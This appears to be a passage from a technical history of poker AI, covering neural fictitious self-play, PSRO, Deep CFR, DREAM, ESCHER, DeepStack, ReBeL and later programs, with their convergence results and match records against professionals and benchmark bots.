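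Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that the professionals became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on, and suggests that they wanted to avoid the later rounds. The early rounds were the right part of the program's play to attack, because Libratus solved each subgame to the end of the hand. *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* explains that this took too much computation in the first half of the game, even with about 600 supercomputer nodes. DeepStack, which another group developed at the same time, could re-solve from the first round because it used a neural network to estimate the value of later positions.

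## Neural networks in place of tables and best responses, 2015 to 2025

Tabular CFR stores separate numbers for every information set, so what it learns about one hand does not help with another. Abstraction lets similar hands share a strategy, but programmers must choose how to group them before solving the game. A neural network can learn which situations to treat alike. It is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. A network that takes a description of an information set as input also produces outputs for sets that were not among its training examples, usually close to its outputs for similar sets.

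Neural networks' outputs contain errors, but the original proofs for fictitious play and CFR assume exact calculations. From 2015, researchers looked for ways to use networks in these algorithms while keeping some of their guarantees.

### Fictitious play on a game tree

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, began with an exact version of fictitious play for game trees. At each iteration, every player computes a best response to the opponents' average strategies and then mixes it into their own average. The mixing has to account for how often each strategy reaches an information set. Let $\pi$ be a player's old average, $\beta$ the new best response and $\alpha$ its share of the new average. Let $x_\pi(I)$ and $x_\beta(I)$ be the products of the player's own action probabilities on the way to $I$. The new average at $I$ is

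$$\pi(I) + \frac{\alpha\, x_\beta(I)}{(1-\alpha)\,x_\pi(I) + \alpha\, x_\beta(I)}\,\big(\beta(I) - \pi(I)\big).$$

Suppose nine of player 1's first ten best responses in Kuhn poker bet the queen, the tenth passes and then folds to a bet, and the eleventh passes and then calls. Then $\alpha = 1/11$ and the reach probabilities are $x_\pi = 1/10$ and $x_\beta = 1$, so the new average strategy calls half the time when it passes and faces a bet. Weighting by $\alpha$ alone would make it call only one time in eleven.

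A method from 1996 averaged strategies without weighting them by how likely each was to reach a given information set. Heinrich and colleagues compared it with a method that uses these weights, running each five times for 400,000 iterations in Leduc poker. The unweighted averages fluctuated, while the weighted ones reliably came much closer to equilibrium. The weighted method is equivalent to fictitious play on complete plans, so it converges in every two-player zero-sum game.

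Fictitious play also converges when the best responses are only approximate, provided their errors shrink to zero, so a program can learn them. If the opponents' strategies are fixed, finding a best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. To learn the average strategy, the program can record its own best-response play and fit a model to it. This weights the strategies automatically, because a strategy that never reaches an information set contributes no examples there.

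Heinrich and colleagues compared this sampled version, still without neural networks, with the exact method, giving each 300 seconds. The exact method did much better in ordinary Leduc poker but learned more slowly with a 60-card deck. In a game equivalent to the last betting round of limit hold'em, with realistic ranges supplied by an expert player, the sampled version reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds. The exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds because it spends as much time on unlikely hands as on likely ones. Whether a fixed amount of learning per iteration guarantees convergence remained an open question.

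### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each player two neural networks. The best-response network estimates the payoff of each action, and a player using it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on a memory of the player's recent games. The average-strategy network gives a probability for each action and trains to imitate the player's past best responses, which are stored in a reservoir. Once the reservoir is full, new examples replace old ones at random, at a rate that keeps it an even sample of all examples since training began.

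In neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), a player can learn a best response to the opponents' average strategies only if the opponents play those averages. But if everyone does that, nobody produces best-response play for the reservoir. Each player therefore follows the best-response network in a tenth of games and the average-strategy network in the rest, and only the best-response games go into the reservoir. Opponents then face a mixture that leans slightly towards the newest best response, which is also the direction in which the average is moving.

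In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, a level the exact method typically takes about 1,000 iterations to reach. Learning diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent examples, and progress stalled when players followed their best responses in half of games instead of a tenth.

They also tried DQN, a reinforcement-learning method known for playing Atari games. DQN learns a deterministic strategy, which is highly exploitable in poker, and its average behaviour did not approach equilibrium either. Its players always used their latest strategies, so their experience covered a narrow and rapidly changing set of situations. NFSP players get most of their experience from playing their average strategies, which change more and more slowly.

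For limit hold'em, the networks received only the cards and the betting history, with no measures of hand strength. NFSP lost to the top three programs of the 2014 computer competition by 52, 17 and 14 mbb/hand, with margins of error of about 9. Heinrich and Silver called this competitive with superhuman programs because programs in the top half of the field beat each other by up to 50 mbb/hand. The version they used in these matches always took the average strategy's most probable action, without randomising. It did better in matches than the average strategy, but match results are a poor measure of its exploitability.

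### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past best response equal weight, including poor early ones. The double oracle algorithm instead chooses the weights by solving a small game. It starts with a few strategies for each player, finds an equilibrium of the matrix game restricted to them, and computes each player's best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. It adds these responses to the matrix and repeats. When neither best response earns more than the current equilibrium, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

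Suppose double oracle starts rock-paper-scissors with both players limited to rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper available, both players choose paper in equilibrium, and the best response is scissors. Adding scissors makes the matrix the whole game, so its equilibrium is the equilibrium of the full game. Double oracle saves no work here because the equilibrium uses every action. It is useful when an equilibrium uses only a small fraction of the possible strategies.

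*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended this loop to games too large for exact best responses. In its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each strategy is a trained neural network, called a policy. The program plays the policies against each other to estimate the payoff matrix and computes a probability distribution over each player's policies. It then trains a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that distribution, adds the new policies to the matrix, and repeats. PSRO is double oracle with approximate best responses if the distribution is an equilibrium of the matrix, and a form of fictitious play if the distribution is uniform over past policies.

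Each pass through the loop requires a full training run for every player, and a new policy may have to relearn basic skills that earlier ones already had. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that the training also needs a lot of data and may not find a good response. If the new policies bring no improvement, the players may be at equilibrium, or the training may have failed. When each player has $K$ policies, adding one to each side also adds $2K + 1$ pairings to the matrix, and each must be played out. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the largest use of computation.

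Lanctot and colleagues reduced the training time with a parallel version that fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. They tested it on laser tag, where players see only part of the map. Policies that had trained only with each other scored 34% to 72% less when paired with partners from a separate run. The parallel version, with ten levels of policies, cut this loss to between 5.5% and 15%.

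In Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version improved faster than NFSP at first, but NFSP ended with lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues attributed this to how the methods randomise. NFSP learns separate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, while PSRO picks a whole policy at the start. By Kuhn's theorem, both approaches can represent the same strategies, but PSRO may need many policies to reproduce every probability. PSRO won more than NFSP from a set of fixed opponents, including a random player, probably because it had trained specifically to exploit other policies.

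### Deep CFR

Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, used networks to imitate CFR instead of fictitious play. Their main test game was flop hold'em, which is limit hold'em without the turn and river. It has more than a billion information sets, and their network had 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR works as follows:

1. Play through the game many times with external sampling, which tries every action of one player (the updating player) and draws the cards and the opponent's actions at random. Both players choose strategies by regret matching on their networks' outputs.
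2. At each of the updating player's information sets, calculate how much more or less each action earned than the current strategy. Store these sampled advantages in a memory.
3. Train a new network, starting from random parameters, to predict the average of the advantages in that memory, which covers all iterations so far.
4. Do the same for the other player, and repeat.
5. After the last iteration, train a separate network on a second memory, which holds the strategies both players used along the way. This network gives the average strategy, which is the final answer.

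Average regrets work as well as the total regrets a table would hold, because regret matching uses only the proportions between regrets. The samples also account for how likely chance and the opponent's play are to lead to each situation, because a situation is sampled more often in iterations where it is more likely.

Deep CFR trains a new network from scratch on each iteration. Continuing to train a single network made the final exploitability about 50% higher, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the old network was getting stuck as its target changed. When no action has positive regret, Deep CFR plays the one with the highest regret instead of choosing at random. Without this rule, exploitability was again about 50% higher. As in NFSP, the memories had to use reservoir sampling, because with a window of recent samples, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full.

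The convergence theorem ties the result to how well the networks fit their data. As the number of iterations grows, with high probability,

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \;\le\; 4\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\,\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\varepsilon_L},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $\varepsilon_L$ limits how far the network's mean squared error can exceed the lowest error possible on the same memory. The factor $|\mathcal{I}_i|$, the number of information sets, makes this very weak in a large game. In flop hold'em, guaranteeing an average regret of one big blind per hand would take an $\varepsilon_L$ of around $10^{-20}$.

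The theorem also assumes that the memory never fills up and that every iteration has equal weight. In the experiments the memories did fill up, and iteration $t$ had weight $t$, as in linear CFR. This weighting sped up learning. The theorem doesn't cover errors in the average-strategy network.

In flop hold'em, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/hand, summed over the two seats, and NFSP reached 47. Deep CFR did about as well as an abstraction with 3.6 million buckets. It needed far fewer samples than either NFSP or the abstraction, but training the networks took most of the running time, so its advantage over NFSP was smaller in hours than in samples.

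Brown and colleagues then compared the methods in full limit hold'em, including three abstractions that they solved with tabular CFR. The table gives win rates in mbb/hand, each with a margin of error of 2.

| Opponent | NFSP | Deep CFR |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | – | +43 |
| Deep CFR | −43 | – |
| Abstraction with 3.3 million buckets | −40 | +6 |
| Abstraction with 33 million buckets | −49 | −6 |
| Abstraction with 330 million buckets | −55 | −11 |

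The largest abstraction was about the size of those used by Polaris, a program that played professionals in 2007. Deep CFR's contribution was to come close to matching a detailed abstraction without hand-designed measures of card strength. It did not set a record for limit hold'em, which Cepheus had essentially solved by 2019.

### DREAM and the variance of single samples

External sampling has to return to the same decision and try every action, which requires an exact simulator of the game. Outcome sampling does not need one, but its estimates are much noisier. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) found in *DREAM* that a version of Deep CFR with outcome sampling performed poorly.

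DREAM reduces the variance with a baseline, which is a second network's estimate of what each action is worth. If the program samples action $a$ with probability $\xi(a)$ and then observes a payoff $u$, it estimates the action's value as

$$b(a) + \frac{u - b(a)}{\xi(a)},$$

where $b(a)$ is the baseline. For actions it did not sample, it uses $b(a)$ itself. The estimate is right on average whatever the baseline is, and a good baseline keeps the correction small. Suppose an action always earns 1.5 and the program samples it one time in ten. Without a baseline, the estimate is 15 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 1.4, it is 2.4 one time in ten and 1.4 otherwise. Both average 1.5, but the standard deviation falls from 4.5 to 0.3.

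The baseline network can take both players' cards as input because it is used only in training, and the strategy still depends only on what the player can see. DREAM saves the advantage network from every iteration, draws one at the start of each game and follows it to the end. This reproduces the average strategy exactly, so DREAM doesn't need a separate network for it. Steinberger and colleagues reported that DREAM had the best results in Leduc poker and flop hold'em of any method that did not need a simulator.

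### ESCHER

DREAM still has to correct for the player's own probability of reaching each information set, and this correction can be very large in long games. *ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) removed it with two changes. A value network estimates what each action is worth in the true history, including hidden information, and the program calculates regrets directly from these estimates instead of from the final payoff. The program also draws the actions of the player being updated from a fixed distribution, such as a uniform one.

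Under a fixed distribution, the chance $w(I)$ that the player's own actions lead to information set $I$ is the same at every iteration. The expected sampled regret is therefore the true counterfactual regret multiplied by the constant $w(I)$. Scaling all the regrets at an information set by the same constant doesn't change the strategy that regret matching produces, so dividing by $w(I)$ is unnecessary.

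McAleer and colleagues proved that a tabular version of ESCHER with exact values converges to an approximate equilibrium with high probability. Their regret bound grows in inverse proportion to the smallest $w(I)$. If a player chooses uniformly among three actions ten times in a row, each possible sequence has a probability of 1/59,049. Long games can therefore still take many iterations, even though each sample is less noisy. ESCHER also depends more on its value network than DREAM does, because errors in ESCHER's value estimates bias the regrets, while errors in DREAM's baseline only add noise.

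In experiments, the variance of ESCHER's estimated regrets was orders of magnitude lower than DREAM's, and both changes were necessary for this. ESCHER's advantage grew with the size of the game. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, it won more than 90% of its games against both DREAM and NFSP.

### Discounted and predictive versions in 2025

Deep CFR can imitate linear CFR by giving later samples more weight, but the faster variants of CFR are harder to imitate. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration, so the result depends on the order in which regrets were added. A network that averages old samples can't reproduce this dependence on order.

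*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* instead builds each network's target from the previous network. The program empties its advantage memory at every iteration and collects new samples $\tilde r^t$, using a baseline like DREAM's. It then trains the new network $R^t$ towards

$$\max\!\big(R^{t-1}(I,a),\,0\big)\,\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha + 1} + \tilde r^{\,t}(I,a).$$

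The first term removes negative totals and discounts the rest, with $\alpha$ set to about 2. A predictive version trains another network on the latest advantages alone and adds its output before choosing the next strategy. Learning from the previous network takes fewer training steps than starting from scratch on all the old samples, but one network's errors can carry over to the next. The two theorems describe what the networks learn on average and do not bound exploitability.

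Both new versions, one discounted and one predictive, converged faster than DREAM and an outcome-sampling Deep CFR in most of eight small games. In flop hold'em, the researchers trained all four on 100 million sampled hands and played them against five rule-based opponents with different styles. Outcome-sampling Deep CFR lost an average of 7.8 chips per hand and DREAM lost 2.0, with a margin of error of 3.1. The discounted version won 11.6 and the predictive version 11.3, so prediction did not visibly help there. Beating rule-based players is weaker evidence than low exploitability, and the comparison left out ESCHER. It included two policy-gradient methods, which performed poorly in all but the simplest game. However, Rudolph and colleagues found in the same year that well-tuned policy-gradient methods did at least as well as NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER.

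Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, questioned whether a network should estimate regrets when the rules of the game are known. They argued that learning about the hands and the strategy at the same time wastes knowledge that a programmer could supply beforehand. Their method trains a network on hand strength before solving begins and keeps the regrets in a table. The network describes each hand as a mixture of a few hundred "advisors", for example 70% of one and 30% of another. The hand's strategy is the same mixture of the advisors' strategies, and its regrets are passed back to the advisors in the same proportions. An ordinary bucket is the special case in which each hand has only one advisor.

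In a hold'em variant with 40 cards and three betting rounds, this method produced clearly lower exploitability than three ways of forming buckets, including the one used in Libratus, when the number of advisors equaled the number of buckets. Fu and colleagues proved that an advisor's regret falls when that advisor acts alone, but they have no proof for the usual case, in which several advisors shape each hand's strategy.

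## Value networks and search from DeepStack to today's poker programs, 2016 to 2026

A chess program looks a few moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to estimate what each resulting position is worth. DeepStack, which researchers in Edmonton and Prague built at about the same time as Libratus, applied this approach to poker with a neural network as the evaluation function. The researchers had to work out what input the network needs when the cards are hidden.

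### What the value of a position depends on

*Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* illustrates the problem with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose player 1 chooses first and hides the choice. Against an equilibrium opponent, all three choices earn zero on average. A program that looked one move ahead and used these values would rate the choices equally, so it might pick rock every time.

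The zeros are correct only while player 2 keeps to the equilibrium strategy, and player 2 would switch to paper if player 1 always chose rock. If player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and player 2 makes the best reply, player 1 earns

$$V(r,p,s) = \min\big(p - 2s,\;\; 2s - r,\;\; 2r - 2p\big).$$

The three terms are player 1's average payoffs against rock, paper and scissors. $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and negative everywhere else (−1/3 with equal probabilities, for example). A search can therefore find the equilibrium strategy if its evaluation function takes the three probabilities as input, but not if it has only a single number for each hidden choice.

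In poker, the corresponding inputs are both players' ranges. A program cannot restrict its search to the cards it holds. If a player with two kings considered only deals in which they have kings, the imagined opponent would in effect know about the kings, as Kubíček and Lisý (2025) explain in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*.

A public belief state consists of everything both players can see and a range for each player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of Kuhn poker after an opening pass. If player 1 follows Kuhn's solution with α = 1/3, Bayes' rule gives player 1 a range of 2/5 jack, 3/5 queen and no king. Player 2 has not acted, so player 2's range is still one third for each card, before accounting for the fact that the players cannot hold the same card.

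Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use an imaginary referee to explain why such a state behaves like a chess position. Each player receives one of 52 cards, which only the referee sees. On each turn, a player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then update both ranges. The players have no private information, yet the game is strategically the same as the original. However, a position now includes 104 probabilities, and a single move consists of 156.

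In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value, so a search can stop at one and use that value. This assumes that the players know each other's strategies, which is reasonable when a program plays itself but not when it plays an unknown opponent.

### How DeepStack plays a hand

DeepStack avoids having to know the opponent's strategy. During a hand it keeps its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with it. When it has to act, it builds a small game tree from the current public state and adds the re-solving gadget, which lets the opponent stop and take the limit instead of playing on. It solves this game with a form of CFR, draws one action from the resulting probabilities and throws the strategy away. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between decisions, the program updates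 what it keeps as follows:

- After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the limits with the opponent's values for that action in the latest solution.
- After a new shared card, it takes the limits for that card from the latest solution and removes impossible hands from its range.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule works because each limit already covers the opponent's best available action. If the opponent chooses another action, the limit is still high enough to be valid, and it gives the opponent no new reason to reach this point in the game. DeepStack therefore never has to round an unusual bet to one on a preset list, because it solves the next tree from the actual pot.

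In the first two betting rounds, DeepStack's search tree stops at the start of the next round, and the network supplies the values from there. On the turn and river, DeepStack solves to the end of the hand, grouping river cards into buckets when it acts on the turn. Limiting the tree's depth to four actions reduces it from $10^{160}$ decision points to at most $10^{17}$. DeepStack also considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, which leaves about $10^7$ decision points. It could solve a tree of that size in under five seconds on one graphics card.

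This search evaluates each position at the edge of its tree many more times than a chess search does. Each iteration of CFR changes the players' strategies, which changes the ranges at those positions, so the program has to run the network on all of them again. The program typically runs 1,000 iterations per decision.

### Training on random situations

DeepStack's main networks take as input the pot size and both players' ranges, represented as probabilities over 1,000 buckets of similar hands. They have seven hidden layers of 500 units each and output a value, as a fraction of the pot, for every hand each player might hold. One player's overall gain should equal the other's loss, so a final step subtracts half of any discrepancy from each player's values. The buckets make the estimates less precise, but the program still distinguishes all its own hands when it chooses an action.

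The researchers worked backwards through the game. They generated 10 million random situations on the turn and solved each to the end of the hand, which took 175 core-years. They trained the turn network on these solutions. To train the flop network, they generated a million situations on the flop and solved each only as far as the turn, where the turn network supplied the values. A third, smaller network learned the average of the flop network's values over all 22,100 possible flops, which saved time before the flop.

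To create a random range, DeepStack's developers sorted the hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, divided the probability between the halves at random, and repeated this within each half. Many of the resulting ranges would never occur in sensible play, but the network has to give usable values for such ranges because CFR produces many strange strategies on its way to a good one.

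The flop network's error measure was about four times as high on new situations as on its training examples, compared with 1.6 times for the turn network. This suggests that a million flop situations were too few.

### The error bound

Moravčík and colleagues proved that errors in the network do limited damage. If the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$ and every search runs $T$ iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the whole strategy after $d$ re-solving steps is at most

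$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ and $j$ are constants that depend on the game. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total error over all the opponent's hands, measured against the closest equilibrium. Each step adds some exploitability because the solver stops early and some because the network is inexact. These errors add up from step to step, but they do not multiply.

The theorem covers an idealized version of the program. It assumes that the search includes every legal bet, but DeepStack's search left out nearly all of them. It also requires limits computed from the opponent's best response, while DeepStack used values from its own self-play, which had worked better in small tests. The theorem's constants could also be large. It shows that search with a value network can approach equilibrium in principle, but it gives little information about how exploitable DeepStack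 was.

### The match and the luck adjustment

The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online between 7 November and 12 December 2016. The researchers asked each to complete 3,000 hands, but only 11 did. They offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three. Over all 44,852 hands played, DeepStack won 492 mbb/hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220.

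A match of 3,000 hands is normally far too short to judge a poker player, so the researchers used AIVAT to remove much of the luck from each player's score. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) combines three adjustments.

The first is for the cards. Suppose that a heart, which comes one time in five, makes the program's position worth 8 big blinds, and that any other card makes it worth −2. The average is zero. If the heart comes, AIVAT subtracts 8 from the program's result, and otherwise it adds 2. In general, the correction for an observed event $o$ is

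$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u(a) \;-\; u(o),$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of each possible event and $u(a)$ the estimated value after it. This averages zero whatever the estimates are, so poor estimates make the adjustment less useful but cannot favour either player.

The second adjustment applies the same formula to the program's own random choices, since the researchers know the probability of each one. If the program bluffs one time in ten and happens to do so when the opponent is about to fold, AIVAT removes some of that luck.

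For the third, AIVAT averages the result over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to make the same bets with each. This works because the opponent could not see the program's cards, and would have acted the same way if the program had made those bets with a different hand.

In tests on no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a hand's result by 68%, even though its estimates came from a very crude abstraction. A match then needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. In Leduc poker, with nearly perfect estimates and equilibrium players, it cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists several editions of the Annual Computer Poker Competition among AIVAT's main uses.

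For DeepStack's match, the researchers took the value estimates for AIVAT from DeepStack's own value networks. The adjusted margin was 486 ± 40 mbb/hand. Without the adjustment, they would have needed about 30 times as many hands to get an interval this narrow. After adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who finished, and significantly ahead of ten. The exception was Martin Sturc, who finished 515 mbb/hand ahead in chips, but AIVAT estimated that DeepStack had outplayed him by 70 ± 119 mbb/hand.

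These margins are much larger than the 147 mbb/hand by which Libratus won two months later, but the two results can't be used to judge which program was stronger. Libratus played four specialists in the two-player game, while DeepStack played general poker professionals, most of whom left early.

Local best response, the simple attacking method that won thousands of mbb/hand from older programs, lost at least 383 mbb/hand to DeepStack in every test. With 56 bet sizes on the turn and river, it lost 775 mbb/hand. These tests exposed no weakness in DeepStack, though a stronger attack might have.

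### Letting the opponent choose a continuation

*Depth Limited Solving*, by Noam Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos (2018), does not use ranges as an input. Its search stops at a fixed depth, and the opponent then chooses one of several strategies for the rest of the game. Each choice gives the position a different value. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations they cannot tell apart.

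In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the three continuations are "play rock", "play paper" and "play scissors". A hidden rock is then worth 0, −1 or 2 to player 1, depending on the continuation, instead of a single zero. With these values the search recovers the full game and finds the 40-40-20 strategy. The researchers proved that this works in general if the opponent can choose any pure strategy, player 1 has played an equilibrium strategy so far, and the values assume that player 1 will continue to do so.

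Programs can offer the opponent only a few continuations, but the opponent chooses among them separately at each information set, so ten continuations at 100 information sets allow $10^{100}$ combinations. The researchers' poker program, Modicum, used ten continuations at the end of the first betting round. They generated these one at a time, each as an approximate best response to the latest solution, much as in double oracle. At the end of the second round, Modicum used four: the blueprint strategy and three variants that respectively fold, call and raise more often.

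Modicum needed 700 core-hours of preparation and played on an ordinary four-core processor. The table gives its results in mbb/hand with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

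Even the theoretically unsound search with a single value helped against these opponents. Its weakness is clearer in exploitability. In a test on a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the flop betting, searching with one value to answer an unlisted bet was more exploitable than rounding the bet to a listed one. With 16 values, the search did almost as well as if the bet had been listed from the start.

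The researchers argued that their approach suits poker better than DeepStack's, which took over a million core-hours to train and had never beaten a leading program in a published match. Their network for the second round had 34 inputs and four outputs, while a network for ranges needs over 2,000 inputs and over 1,000 outputs. Their search also needs to evaluate each position only once. But their method requires first computing a good blueprint for the whole game. A network that learns values for all ranges does not need a blueprint, so it is better suited to a program that starts from nothing.

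### ReBeL

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, started from nothing in this sense. It improved its network by playing itself, using search to choose the moves. ReBeL, the program that Brown, Bakhtin and their colleagues at Facebook described in 2020, does the same with public belief states. They compared DeepStack's training on random situations to learning Go by scattering stones on the board. ReBeL trains on situations that its own searches produce:

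1. Start from the public belief state at the beginning of the game and build a tree of limited depth. In poker, this goes to the end of the betting round.
2. Run CFR on this tree. On each iteration, work out the ranges at the edge of the tree and use the value network to estimate what each hand is worth there.
3. Store the average value of each hand at the root as a training example for the value network. Optionally, store the strategies to train a second network that gives later searches a better starting point.
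4. Pick one of the CFR iterations at random and follow its strategies to the edge of the tree. One player sometimes acts at random, so that training covers unusual situations.
5. Treat the public belief state there as the new root, and repeat until the hand ends.

The random choice in step 4 matters because the search runs the network on the ranges from every iteration. If training followed only the final strategy, the network would never be trained on the ranges from the other iterations.

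The network estimates a value for each hand because CFR needs those values to choose between actions. Brown and colleagues proved that the hand values also give the slope of $V$, meaning how $V$ changes as player 1's range shifts towards each hand. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, $V$ is the minimum of three linear functions of that range. In every two-player zero-sum game, $V$ is the minimum of such linear functions, one for each strategy of player 2.

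### Why ReBeL converges

The convergence proof works backwards from the end of the game. The last trees contain no estimates, so CFR finds their values to within a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Once the network has learned these values, the trees one stage earlier have accurate values at their edges, and the same argument applies at each earlier stage, back to the first decision. The proof assumes an idealised network that stores the latest value for every situation it has seen. A real network has to generalise, and the theorem does not bound the resulting errors.

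Even with good value estimates, a search that trusts its estimate of the opponent's range can be exploited by an unfamiliar opponent, as in unsafe solving. DeepStack guards against this with limits on the opponent's values. ReBeL instead picks a random CFR iteration and acts as if both players had followed that iteration's strategies.

In the rock-paper-scissors variant, the program may therefore choose paper with certainty on one occasion and rock on another. Since the opponent does not know which iteration the program picked, only the average over iterations matters, and that average approaches an equilibrium. Brown and colleagues proved that the remaining exploitability depends on the network's error and the number of iterations. The same method would work with DeepStack's networks.

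In poker, however, they used a variant of CFR that computes the ranges from the average strategy so far, with a shortcut they could not prove sound. This variant beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/hand, while the version with the proof lost to it by 10.

### ReBeL's results and limits

Measured by exploitability, ReBeL came about as close to equilibrium in a simplified hold'em that starts on the turn as CFR did after 125 iterations on the full game. A network trained on random ranges, without DeepStack's buckets or its method for generating ranges, learned nothing useful. In a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Dice, with one six-sided die per player, ReBeL's exploitability was 0.024, compared with 0.002 for CFR on the whole game with the same number of iterations.

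In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/hand and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4, where ± gives one standard error. It also beat Dong Kim, the professional who had lost least to Libratus, by 165 ± 69 over 7,500 hands after adjusting for luck. That margin is statistically significant at the usual level, but it comes from a short match against one player. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 ± 78, so the two results can't establish which program was better. Libratus had also beaten Baby Tartanian8 by far more than ReBeL did.

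ReBeL's advance was that it needed little poker knowledge from its designers. They limited it to at most nine actions at each decision, based on common bet sizes, but did not group any hands into buckets, even those that differ only in suit. Unlike earlier programs, it could also handle different stack sizes without retraining. The researchers released only the Liar's Dice code and kept the poker code private, partly because people could use it to cheat.

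Generating the training examples alone took 90 machines with eight graphics processors each. The method's main limit is the size of its input, which grows with the number of information sets in a public state. That number is 1,326 per player in hold'em, but it is unmanageable in games such as Stratego, where the players have little common knowledge. The guarantees also hold only for two-player zero-sum games.

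### Programs that followed ReBeL

Student of Games, DeepMind's algorithm for games with and without hidden information, has the same basic design as ReBeL. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes both as AlphaZero's combination of search and a learned value function, applied to public belief states. In chess, each player's range contains one possibility, so the belief state is the position. Li and colleagues used ReBeL's training loop in RL-CFR, their program that chooses its own bet sizes.

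Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed for training. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a successor called TurboReBeL, whose title reports a 250-fold speedup in learning from belief states.

All the programs so far need the rules of the game to build a tree. Kubíček and Lisý's LAMIR, from October 2025, learns a model of the game instead. One network turns a player's observations into a short list of numbers. A second takes both players' lists and their actions and predicts the next lists, the reward and whether the game has ended. A third predicts which actions are legal. LAMIR trains these networks on recorded games and searches with the learned model.

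It also learns an abstraction that sorts a player's information sets in each public state into a fixed number of groups, placing together those that seem to call for similar play. This keeps the search small even when shared knowledge leaves more than $10^{18}$ possible states. However, the groups can make a player forget earlier information, which removes the usual guarantees.

In small games, LAMIR's search produced less exploitable strategies than those of the network trained alongside it, which played without search. In large games, it beat that network up to 80% of the time. LAMIR handles only games without chance events, so it cannot yet play poker.

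### Poker programs since 2022

GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that combines self-play training, neural networks and search during play, has the strongest published result against Slumbot. ("GTO", for "game theory optimal", is poker players' term for equilibrium play.) *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands in 2022, and gives about 5 bb/100 as a typical win rate for a strong professional.

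An agent can beat Slumbot without search. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VRPO, an agent that plays directly from its network. After training for 63 hours on four graphics cards, it beat Slumbot by 3.3 ± 1.9 bb/100 over a million hands.

| Program | Year of result | Win over Slumbot (bb/100) | Search during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modicum | 2018 | 1.1 ± 0.9 | yes |
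| ReBeL | 2020 | 4.5 ± 0.5 | yes |
| GTO Wizard AI | 2022 | 19.4 ± 4.1 | yes |
| VRPO | 2026 | 3.3 ± 1.9 | no |

The ranges include more than one kind of interval, and the programs may have faced different versions of Slumbot. The order also doesn't show which programs are less exploitable.

### Language models against GTO Wizard AI

In March 2026 Provost and colleagues opened GTO Wizard AI to outside programs as a standard opponent and tested 14 general-purpose language models against it. Each model received a written description of the hand and had to reply with an action, without tools or examples. They had each model play 5,000 hands and adjusted the scores with AIVAT. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 bb/100. GPT-4, the oldest model tested, lost 136.2 bb/100, more than the 64.6 a player loses by always folding.

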